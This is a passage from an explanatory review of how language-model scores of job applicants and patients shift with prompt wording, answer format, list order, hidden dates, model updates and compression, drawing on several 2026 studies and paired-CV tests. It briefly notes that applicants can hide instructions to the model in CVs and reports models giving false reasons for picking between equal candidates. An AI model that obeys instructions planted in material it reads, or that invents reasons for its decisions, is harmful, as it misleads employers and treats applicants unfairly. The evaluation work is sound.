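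Toxicity scores changed the most, especially between scales with and without negative numbers. Political leaning has two opposite ends, but toxicity runs from none to a lot, so it is unclear what −5 should mean. Negative numbers also affect people's answers. In a 1991 experiment that Jo and colleagues cite, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than from 0 to 10. Depression severity also runs from none to a lot, so a scale with negative numbers may not suit it, though the study did not test scores for people.

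### Six ways to judge the same CV

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared answer formats in hiring. They took 14 job descriptions from India and had a language model write a CV for each that contained only the required qualifications. From each CV they made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 CVs in all. Four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, judged them in six formats:

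- shortlist or reject
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two CVs, with ties allowed
- a ranking of four CVs

For the single-CV judgements, the researchers made 20 calls per CV at temperature 0. The table shows how many of the 14 jobs had a worse average result after three required qualifications were removed from the CV. The last column gives the score cut-off that best reproduces the same model's shortlist-or-reject decisions.

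| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade 1–5 | Score 0–100 | Matching cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 73 |

Scores from 0 to 100 showed the loss most often, but the test for them was also the easiest to pass. Any drop in the average counted, even from 72.0 to 71.9, and random variation alone could produce a drop up to half the time. The average fell in 13 or 14 of the 14 jobs, well above what chance would produce. But when a CV gained three preferred qualifications, Nemotron's scores rose in only nine jobs, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

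A lower score did not always lead to a different decision. For a backend software engineer role, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV lacked the three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the weaker CV every time the researchers asked for a decision.

By these cut-offs, a score of 60 goes with a shortlisting from MiniMax or Nemotron and a rejection from DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. An employer who switched models and kept the old cut-off would change who gets an interview. Even the best cut-off reproduced DeepSeek's and GPT-OSS's own decisions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on shortlisted and rejected CVs) of only 78% to 80%. Asking one of these models for a score instead of a decision will therefore often change a CV's outcome.

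On the checklist, all four models reliably detected added qualifications but were much less reliable at detecting missing ones, with rates from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. A checklist at least lets a recruiter look for each qualification in the CV, which is useful because the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions. Applicants can also sway the results by hiding instructions to the model in their CVs.

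A model that did not respond to an edit was not always wrong. When 15 experts compared the original CVs with edited ones, about 20% of their judgements contradicted the researchers' intended order.

### First or last on the list

Roy and colleagues showed the models each pair of CVs in both orders and each group of four in all 24 orders. All four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it was shown second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it was shown first, although some of the other answers may have been ties. In groups of four, the strongest CV did best when it was shown last and worse the nearer it was to the top of the list.

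Other tests have found the opposite preference, for options listed early. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank groups of four applicants for jobs, loans or urgent medical care. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank slightly, by 0.11 places on average. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports a stronger preference for early positions in lists of up to 160 options, in tasks unrelated to hiring. Reversing the numbers attached to the options showed that their order was mainly responsible. An employer therefore cannot correct for position by assuming that the last applicant always has the advantage.

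*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-4 with hiring prompts designed to give a candidate a 50% chance of selection. The chance was often close to 0% or 100% instead, and it changed markedly with the order of the candidates.

Letting the model declare a tie helps when applicants are equally good. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the models tied all four applicants every time their applications had the same content. A prompt that forbade ties would have forced an arbitrary ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their instructions and found no measurable change in the gap between racial groups in a name-swap test. That result concerns group averages, so some individual scores could have risen and others fallen without affecting it.

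### The date in the hidden instructions

Many models receive a system prompt, a block of text placed before the user's prompt, and for some models the software inserts today's date into it. An employer who sends the same request on Monday and Tuesday may therefore send two different prompts. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured how the date affected six open models on four general benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming. They kept everything else fixed and always took the most probable token, so only the date could change the answers.

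Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy changed by only about two percentage points because the switches mostly cancelled out. In a test of 1,000 questions, for example, 43 answers might go from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right. The result would change for 66 questions, but accuracy would fall by only two points. An employer who monitored only overall accuracy would miss most of these changes, though each one would matter to the applicant concerned.

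Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the batch size did. The benchmarks contained no profiling tasks, so the rate for applicants could be higher or lower, probably depending on how many of them are close to a cut-off.

Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date and recording it with each result. When they kept the date and everything else fixed, reruns gave identical text. The result still depends on the chosen date, though, and sometimes the date is relevant. A CV that says "team leader since 2021" describes more experience in 2026 than in 2024, so a hiring system with a permanently fixed date would increasingly underestimate people's experience.

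A chatbot's memory is another hidden input. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, warn that results are hard to replicate when researchers leave memory on. If a recruiter pastes Dana's answer into a personal account, earlier conversations could affect her rating, and a colleague using the same prompt could get a different rating.

### What several prompts, balanced order and separate scoring can fix

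Averaging over several prompts, or taking a majority vote when the outputs are labels, reduces the error that comes from any one wording. When Liu combined ten prompts by majority vote on the question task, agreement between the resulting labels rose from 71% to about 95% for GPT-4o mini. The gain may be partly artificial, because two random sets of ten prompts from a pool of 20 share five on average. Unless Liu kept the sets separate, some of the agreement came from both sets including the same prompts' votes.

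Voting also costs ten times as much and does not correct errors that all the prompts share, such as an instruction to count "erm" as a sign of anxiety. The choice of prompts also matters. Liu wrote all 20 alone and notes that different researchers would probably have produced more variation.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes an experiment that randomised the order of candidates so that any advantage of position would spread evenly over many comparisons. This works well for research averages, but an individual applicant goes through the system once. Suppose the model picks the stronger of two applicants 90% of the time when she is listed second but 50% of the time when she is listed first. Random ordering gives her a 70% chance before the order is drawn, but if she is then listed first, her chance is 50%.

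When a model compares two applicants, showing it the pair in both orders is fairer than using a single order. If the model picks the same applicant both times, position did not decide the result. If it picks whoever comes second both times, the model has no usable preference and the employer has to choose in some other way. Trying every order is impractical for longer lists, as ten applicants can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Rotating the list so that everyone appears once in each position takes only ten requests, but an applicant may then always follow the same rival.

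Scoring each applicant in a separate request removes the order effect, because there is no list. The wording, the scale and the hidden date can still change the score, and the employer needs a cut-off. Roy and colleagues advise hiring teams to calibrate the system for each job, perhaps with a small pilot study. The pilot needs an independent judgement of who is qualified. MiniMax's matching cut-off of 53 reproduces most of the model's own decisions, including its decision to shortlist the software engineer who scored 59.5 but lacked three required qualifications.

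## Replacing or updating the model

Roy and colleagues' hiring test showed that switching models can change who gets an interview even if the cut-off stays the same. The employer may not have chosen the switch, because providers update and retire their models.

### Two models, the same applicants

Suppose an employer has two models score Dana and two rivals for conscientiousness out of 20, with a pass mark of 11.

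| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 14 | 10 |
| First rival | 12 | 9 |
| Second rival | 10 | 6 |

As with the two prompt wordings in the earlier example, both models rank people in the same order, but at the same pass mark two people pass with model A and nobody passes with model B.

Each score is a sum of four parts:

$$x_{pm} = \mu + a_p + b_m + e_{pm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is how far person $p$ is above or below it, and $b_m$ is how much model $m$ raises or lowers everyone's scores. The remainder, $e_{pm}$, combines random error with any effect specific to that person and model, such as the model scoring that person's writing style unusually high. An evaluator with only one score for each pairing cannot separate the two.

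Suppose that over many applicants and models the variance is 4 between people, 5 between models and 1 for the remainder. The reliability for ranking people leaves out the variance between models, because a generous model adds the same amount to everyone:

$$\frac{4}{4 + 1} = 0.80$$

The reliability of the absolute scores includes it:

$$\frac{4}{4 + 5 + 1} = 0.40$$

These are the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the intraclass correlation, calculated across models instead of wordings. The absolute-agreement version is the right one for a fixed cut-off, because the cut-off stays the same when a change of model shifts the scores. In this example, two randomly chosen models' scores for one person typically differ by more (the difference has a standard deviation of √12, or 3.5) than one model's scores for two randomly chosen people (√10, or 3.2).

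The low figure matters less to an employer who keeps the same model permanently, because the employer can set a pass mark that suits how high or low that model tends to score. It matters when the model may change, or when several employers use different models but interpret the scores in the same way. Averaging the scores of five models would raise the two reliabilities to 0.95 and 0.77, but would cost five times as much.

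### Depression ratings from 880 configurations

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Baihan Lin (2026) measured these variances for real people. (A different Lin wrote *From Prompts to Constructs*.) The data came from interviews with 189 adults, conducted by an on-screen animated character that a human operator controlled from another room. Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores each of eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. Thirty percent of the participants screened positive, meaning they scored at least 10 out of 24.

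Lin used 11 open models, all small enough to run on a single workstation, to fill in the same questionnaire from the transcripts. The prompts came in five wordings, including one that used the questionnaire's own terms, one that told the model it was an experienced psychiatrist, and one that told it to answer as the participant would. The models saw either the participant's words or the whole conversation, and they answered in digits or letters. Together with several ways of calculating the total, these choices made 880 configurations, and Lin applied all of them to every interview. Lin used the probability of each possible answer instead of sampling one, so none of the differences between configurations came from random sampling.

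The table shows where the variation in the summed symptom scores came from.

| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format in combination | 15.8% |
| Person | 10.5% |
| Person and model in combination | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| All other combinations | 22.0% |

The choice of model affected the scores nearly three times as much as stable differences between the people did. With one model, one wording and one answer format, reliability was 0.37 for ranking people and 0.11 for absolute scores. Averaging over all the models, wordings and formats raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.55, so even the averaged absolute scores were not dependable.

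No participant got the same screening decision from all 880 configurations. One participant, who had reported mild symptoms (a total score of 5), screened positive with half of them.

Some of the models were simply bad at the task, so Lin also looked at the 540 configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive screen gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, and 0.50 is no better than guessing. Two of these better configurations, picked at random, still disagreed about 40% of the participants on average. Lin splits such disagreement into two parts:

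$$f + s = |f - s| + 2\min(f, s)$$

Here $f$ is the share of participants whom only the first configuration flags, and $s$ is the share whom only the second flags. The first term on the right is the disagreement that must occur because one configuration flags more people than the other. It accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement.

Typical configurations of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people like the participants, 30 of whom would screen positive, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the positives, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. If a clinic swapped one model for the other, at least 56 of the 100 people would get a different decision. Lin chose this pair because it showed the largest gap among models with similar AUCs, so most swaps would change fewer decisions. Across all pairs of configurations that differed only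 in the model, the median share of decisions that changed was 35%.

A clinic can partly fix this by resetting the cut-off. Lin used the questionnaire results of 40 participants to choose a cut-off for each configuration that flagged about the right share of people, then tested the cut-offs on the remaining participants. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement arises because the configurations rank participants' depression differently, which no cut-off can change. When configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 all had to flag the same number of people, they still classified 18% of participants differently.

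The main pattern held in 86 further interviews from the same laboratory, where the model explained 26.2% of the variation and the person 13.0%. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for the strongest current models. Lin's largest model had 21 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and none of Lin's models could reason before answering. Larger models ranked people better and their configurations agreed more, but those configurations still varied by tens of percentage points in how many people they flagged. The exact shares of variation also depend on which models and prompts Lin included, but the model still explained three times as much variation as the person when Lin kept only one neutral wording, format and view of the conversation.

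### Psychiatrists had the same problem

Lin compares these results with a crisis in psychiatry. In a 1971 study, American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed about the diagnosis. Researchers later found poor agreement for most diagnostic categories, and the profession responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews.

Explicit criteria may help less with language models. Lin's prompts already contained the eight symptoms and the meaning of each answer, but the models still applied them at very different levels of severity. Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026), who work for the New York company Deliberate Solutions, tested more detailed criteria in *ADAPTS*. They built a system that gives each symptom to a separate model call, which searches the interview for evidence, writes a justification and then scores the symptom. They ran it with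 five models on 204 interviews, in which clinicians had asked about depression and anxiety to rate them on the Hamilton scales, and used clinicians' ratings as the reference labels.

| Model and scale | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Average error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro, anxiety | 0.93 | 0.93 | 2.2 |
| GPT OSS, anxiety | 0.91 | 0.83 | 3.9 |
| Llama Scout 4, anxiety | 0.62 | 0.21 | 16.6 |
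| Claude Sonnet, depression | 0.83 | 0.76 | 3.6 |
| Llama Scout 4, depression | 0.84 | 0.74 | 4.4 |

These correlations compare a model with clinicians, whereas Lin's compare configurations with one another. They are much higher than Lin's, probably because the interviews asked directly about the symptoms and most of the models were more capable. But a model that ranks patients well can still score them at the wrong level. On depression, Llama Scout had the highest consistency of the five models and also the largest average error. On anxiety, it scored far too high on a scale that runs to 52 in the version used. A clinic that replaced Gemini with Llama and kept its anxiety cut-off would probably flag many more patients.

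Vail and colleagues then added written conventions to the depression prompts, such as not counting insomnia with an obvious outside cause. Consistency rose for all five models, though only slightly for Claude. Absolute agreement rose for GPT OSS and Llama, fell for Gemini and Claude, and stayed the same for DeepSeek R1. The conventions improved the ranking of patients but did not bring the models to a common level.

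### Twelve invented students

Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) report seemingly contrary evidence in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* They had 34 models read written profiles of 12 students and rate how likeable and easy to get along with each student seemed. The models ranked the students almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.948 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings).

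The researchers created profiles of fictional students, four meant to come across as attractive, four as mixed and four as unattractive. They specified the students' traits, had a language model draft the profiles and edited the drafts. The attractive students were warm and generous, with at most a harmless flaw, while the unattractive ones showed traits such as contempt, entitlement or aggression. On a scale from 1 to 7, the groups averaged 6.16, 4.70 and 2.93. Almost any rater who understood the text would put the groups in roughly that order.

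Widely spaced cases make reliability look higher, and a shortlist of similar applicants makes it look lower, because the variance between people changes while the errors stay the same. The table uses the values from the earlier example, a variance of 5 between models and a remainder of 1, and changes only the people.

| Variance between people | Reliability for ranking | Reliability of absolute scores |
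| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (a shortlist of similar applicants) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 4 (the original example) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 36 (profiles written to differ) | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The models are no better in the bottom row than in the top one. An employer who tested a system on obviously strong and weak applications would get figures like those in the bottom row, then use the system on applicants like those in the top row. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that their small, structured set of profiles may have contributed to the close match they found between models and people.

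Even with these profiles, the models used the scale differently. Their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09. Some models' ratings also varied more than twice as widely as others', which correcting for the difference in averages would not fix.

Individual human raters were not a firm standard either. When 198 people rated six of the characters, rewritten as employees, the absolute-agreement correlation for a single person was about 0.55. The average rating from around 100 people was very stable and ranked the profiles much as the models did, although the models rated the attractive characters higher and the unattractive ones lower than people did. If a new model disagrees with a recruiter's colleague, the model is therefore not necessarily at fault.

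### An update that changed most of the answers

A provider's update has the same effect as a change of model, but the user may not know it has happened. The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

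By June, GPT-4 had stopped following an instruction in the prompt to think step by step. In March it wrote out its working, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged about four, and nearly every answer was "No". Half of the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "No" would have scored 50%.

Chen and colleagues also measured mismatch, the share of questions on which the two versions gave different final answers. On a second task, counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between versions. But when they put questions to the same version again, its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, according to figures that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) quotes from their work.

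These models are long out of date. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so the comparison shows how an update can change behaviour, not that a fixed version changed. The model behind an undated name can still change without the user choosing a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two tests of ChatGPT-5 in 2026, two months apart, using a name that OpenAI can point at a newer version. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

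### The same accuracy with different mistakes

A model's answers can change after an update while its overall accuracy stays the same, which is harder to notice than a large fall in accuracy. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini sort 12 school mathematics tasks by how much thinking each requires. They repeated the test seven weeks later, after Google had moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini got 7 of the 12 right in each test, but half of the results had changed, three from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

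Coteach, a tool for teachers that runs on Anthropic's Claude, fell from nine correct answers to six. Its developer does not publish version information, so Fox and colleagues could not tell whether an update caused the drop. When they added two solved examples per category to the prompt, Coteach returned to nine and Gemini rose to eight.

There were only 12 items, and they were mathematics tasks rather than people. Each model classified each task once per condition, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, as with the changes of date, an employer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss such switches.

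### The same founders, a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about decisions on people. It tested whether a model's bias stayed the same over time, again using invented people. Each prompt told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, gave it a short pitch for a start-up, and asked it to decide whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university changed between prompts.

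The names signalled two genders and six origins, with three names for each combination. The universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the less prestigious Utah, Sussex and Harbin Institute of Technology. Combining names and universities gave 216 founders. For each pitch, each model judged each founder 25 times, which took 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 calls in total.

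Only one of the four models in the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini had requested it by a dated name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which is supposed to identify one fixed version, and the prompts were exactly the same. The table shows some of the differences in the amount invested as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.20 is conventionally considered small and 0.50 medium.

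| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite over other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female over male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966. An audit would have found a preference for French names in 2025 but none a year later.

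The statistical evidence is good for the overall pattern of change but weaker for each effect. Because each name appears in many calls, the calls are not independent, so Facchini's stricter tests treat the 36 names as the units. In those tests, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed when taken together (p = 0.005), but none had clearly changed by itself. Facchini also did not record which model answered in 2025 and relies on the saved program to identify it. The hypotheses about change over time were formed after the first two rounds, so these results need a new test.

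Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. This change passed the stricter test. Anthropic may have changed something about how it ran the model, because the first five repetitions in the October run took 48 minutes and the other 20 took only 18. However, Facchini reran each model only once and so cannot tell how much the elite advantage would vary without such a change.

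### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, such as by changing the hardware, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model, though the old name may still work. For example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026, a change it announced in its changelog. Users cannot tell the two kinds of drift apart from the answers alone, and Facchini does not claim to know which one affected GPT-4.1.

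Facchini could not retest the other three models from the first round because Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Facchini tested their successors instead, along with a newer OpenAI model. The amounts in the table are the average advantage of founders from elite universities, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

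| Older model and successor | Advantage before | Advantage after | d before | d after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411, 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Mistral's advantage fell in euros, but its d more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less (a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000). An audit that reports only d would suggest that the bias had grown.

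In all four pairs, the newer model's overall pattern differed from the older model's. For the elite advantage alone, only DeepSeek's change was clear after Facchini corrected for the number of tests. Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day but tested the models in the other three pairs a year apart, so differences in those pairs could also come from the gap in time.

The advantage DeepSeek gave elite founders also shifted from how much money they received toward whether they were funded. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new model funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the elite group's advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. If an investment fund had responded to the first audit by subtracting €30,435 from every offer to an elite founder, then switched to the new model, those founders would get about €21,000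 less than others. The larger bias, in who gets funded, would remain.

### Why the direction lasts longer than the number

Founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers and all three dates. Facchini then tried six pitches with six models, and the advantage was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call the advantage unfair, since investors might have sound reasons to value a degree from an elite university.

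Facchini attributes the models' preference for elite graduates to their training text, which is similar across providers and reflects investors' past preference for such graduates. A new model learns from much the same text, so it tends to acquire the same preference. The preference affects answers more or less strongly depending on the model, its later training and its settings, which change with every release. This explanation is consistent with a preference that keeps the same direction across models but varies in strength, though the study did not test it.

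An audit's general warning can stay accurate for longer than its figures. In October 2026, models of this kind still favoured elite universities, but the audited system no longer favoured them by 0.47 standard deviations. Auditors certify the specific figure, and New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

The same reasoning does not apply to every bias. The French-name effect, which was measured with only three names per gender, disappeared in GPT-4.1, so a single audit would not have shown which of its findings would last.

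### How much notice providers give

An employer who knows that a provider will soon withdraw a model can score the same applicants with the old and new models and choose a new cut-off. This is only possible while both models are running. Facchini compared the notice that providers promise with the notice they gave.

| Provider or host | Stated minimum notice | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
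| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 still available |

OpenAI allows itself a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but gave no reason in this case. The companies state these periods in documentation they can edit at any time. None of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, though large customers may have negotiated better terms. Facchini was the only person who coded the documents, with help from a language model, so nobody has measured how much a second reader would agree.

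These periods apply to retirements, but version drift usually has no date. OpenAI states that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but it does not say when these changes happen.

### Dated snapshots and locally held weights

Requesting a model by its dated name is an easy precaution that prevents the provider from moving the user to a newer version without notice. Of the providers Facchini examined, only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a fixed name will not change, but this promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

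Outsiders find such changes hard to detect. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that most existing checks test whether a provider has substituted a different model. Because these checks average out the variation within each model, they can miss a changed configuration of the same snapshot.

The other option is for the employer to run a model with public weights (parameters) on its own computers. The employer then decides when anything changes. Facchini considers a conventional audit adequate in that case.

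Open weights give this control only to someone who has their own copy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. They found 37 probable unannounced changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by outside companies. Only services that reveal their probabilities could be tested, so the count is not evidence that open models are less stable than closed ones. The test also does not show whether a shift was large enough to change anybody's score.

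Screening decisions can also change when an employer keeps its own copy of the model's weights. Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B on the same workstation, once at higher numerical precision and once as a compressed file with different software. With the same prompts and interviews, a median of 21% of decisions changed, and up to 35% in the worst configuration. An employer who compresses a model to save memory has therefore, in practice, replaced it. Lin advises treating any change of model, precision, software, transcription or wording as a new instrument that needs validation.

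Local models also have drawbacks. The employer has to pay for the computers and maintain them, and a model small enough to run on modest hardware may rank people less well, as the smaller models in Lin's study did. A frozen model also keeps its errors, so one that ranks applicants from less prestigious universities too low today will still do so next year.

Local weights make most sense when scores from different dates have to be comparable, as when a clinic follows a patient's depression over months. If the model changes between two visits, the clinic cannot tell whether a different score reflects a change in the patient or in the model. For a single round of hiring, a dated snapshot will usually last long enough, provided the employer scores everyone within a short period and resets the cut-off for the next round. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, a rejected applicant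 who was scored with it cannot be retested on the same model. Together AI has also stopped serving DeepSeek-V3.1, but anyone who kept a copy of its weights can still run it.

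## Changing details that should not affect the result

An evaluator can also keep the system the same and change the applicant's material. Nobody knows the correct conscientiousness score for Dana's 250-word answer, but we do know how some changes should affect it. The score should stay the same if the first name on her answer changes, and it should not fall if she adds a second good example of organising people. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. When they cannot tell whether a program's output for one input is right, they check whether its outputs for two related inputs are consistent.

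In a paired test, the evaluator changes one feature and holds everything else fixed. The evaluator has to state in advance whether the result should change, because it is easy to think of a reason afterwards why a detail such as a hobby mattered.

A sound system has to react to some changes and ignore others. A system that gives every applicant a score of 70 is unaffected by a change of name, but it also gives 70 to an applicant who lacks a licence the job requires.

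### Two rules for comparing candidates

Castleman and colleagues build both kinds of test from two rules, which they call axioms. For a job $j$, they divide everything on a CV into relevant and irrelevant attributes. If $R_j(c)$ is the set of relevant attributes that candidate $c$ has, the first axiom is

$$R_j(c) \supset R_j(c') \Rightarrow c \succ_j c'$$

A candidate who has all of a rival's relevant attributes and at least one more should win. The second axiom covers two candidates who match on everything relevant:

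$$R_j(c) = R_j(c') \Rightarrow c \sim_j c'$$

They should count as equal, whatever else differs between them.

Suppose the warehouse job requires a forklift licence and supervisory experience, and the employer would also like a first-aid certificate. Dana has the licence and the experience. A copy of her CV should rank above the original if it adds the certificate, below it if it omits the licence, and equal to it if it changes only the name. The axioms don't determine how Dana should rank against a rival who has the experience and the certificate but no licence, because neither candidate has everything the other has.

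Let $P_j$ be the screener's choice between two candidates, with $\bot$ meaning that it abstains. Castleman and colleagues then calculate one score for a set $S$ of unequal pairs and another for a set $E$ of equal pairs:

$$\text{criterion validity} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(c^+,c^-) \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[P_j(c^+, c^-) = c^+\right]$$

$$\text{discriminant validity} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(c_A,c_B) \in E} \mathbf{1}\left[P_j(c_A, c_B) = \bot\right]$$

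The first is the share of unequal pairs in which the screener picks the stronger candidate, and the second is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains. Psychologists usually reserve "criterion validity" for agreement with an outside standard such as job performance, and these pairs do not measure that agreement.

Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which a screener picks the stronger candidate. If it compares 20 such pairs and picks the stronger candidate in 16, picks the weaker in one and abstains in three, it scores 0.80. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains. If it compares 20 pairs of an equally strong man and woman, and abstains in 14, picks the woman in five and picks the man in one, it scores 0.70. Castleman and colleagues call an undeserved win over-assessment, and here the rate is 0.25 for women and 0.05 for men. A screener that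 always abstained would score 0 on criterion validity and 1 on discriminant validity, while one that always picked by coin toss would score about 0.50 and 0.

When a system is not allowed to abstain, the evaluator can check only that each group wins about half of the equal pairs. This is a weaker test, because a model that always preferred the woman for nursing jobs and the man for engineering jobs could pass it if the evaluator pooled the results across jobs.

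### How nine models did

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories, mostly in technology, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. Language models listed each job's required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base CV that met exactly the required ones. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones.

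For the equal pairs, the researchers reworded the base CV and gave each copy a different demographic signal. Some signals were names associated with Black or white men or women. Others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for the group. The full set had 6,809 pairs, and the researchers checked 80 CV pairs by hand.

The table gives the results for software engineering jobs, averaged over the three sizes of difference in qualifications.

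| Model | Criterion validity | Discriminant validity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Llama 3.3 70B handles pairs of equally qualified candidates well partly because it abstains so readily, so an audit that tested only equal pairs would rank it among the best models. When two candidates differed by one qualification, it picked the better one in at most half of the pairs across all jobs, and 94% of all its errors were abstentions. Gemma 3 12B nearly always picks the stronger candidate, but it also picks a winner in most equal pairs.

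The balance between the two scores depends on the prompt. After a person reworded it, Gemma's criterion validity fell to 0.69 and its discriminant validity rose to 0.89. When a language model reworded it, Claude Sonnet 4's criterion validity stayed at 0.97, but its discriminant validity fell from 0.95 to 0.72.

Small differences in qualifications were the hardest to detect. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, scoring 0.87 or 0.93 depending on which model had written the CVs, while GPT-4o mini scored only 0.50 or 0.59. When a job attracts many similar applicants, these small differences matter most.

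When models failed to abstain, their answers sometimes described the candidates as equally qualified and then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting. The two CVs also differed in wording, so the demographic signal may not have caused the choice. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, where the text was identical apart from the name or a similar detail, the result was a tie every time. The models in that test were newer, but the contrast suggests that differences in wording explain many of the arbitrary choices.

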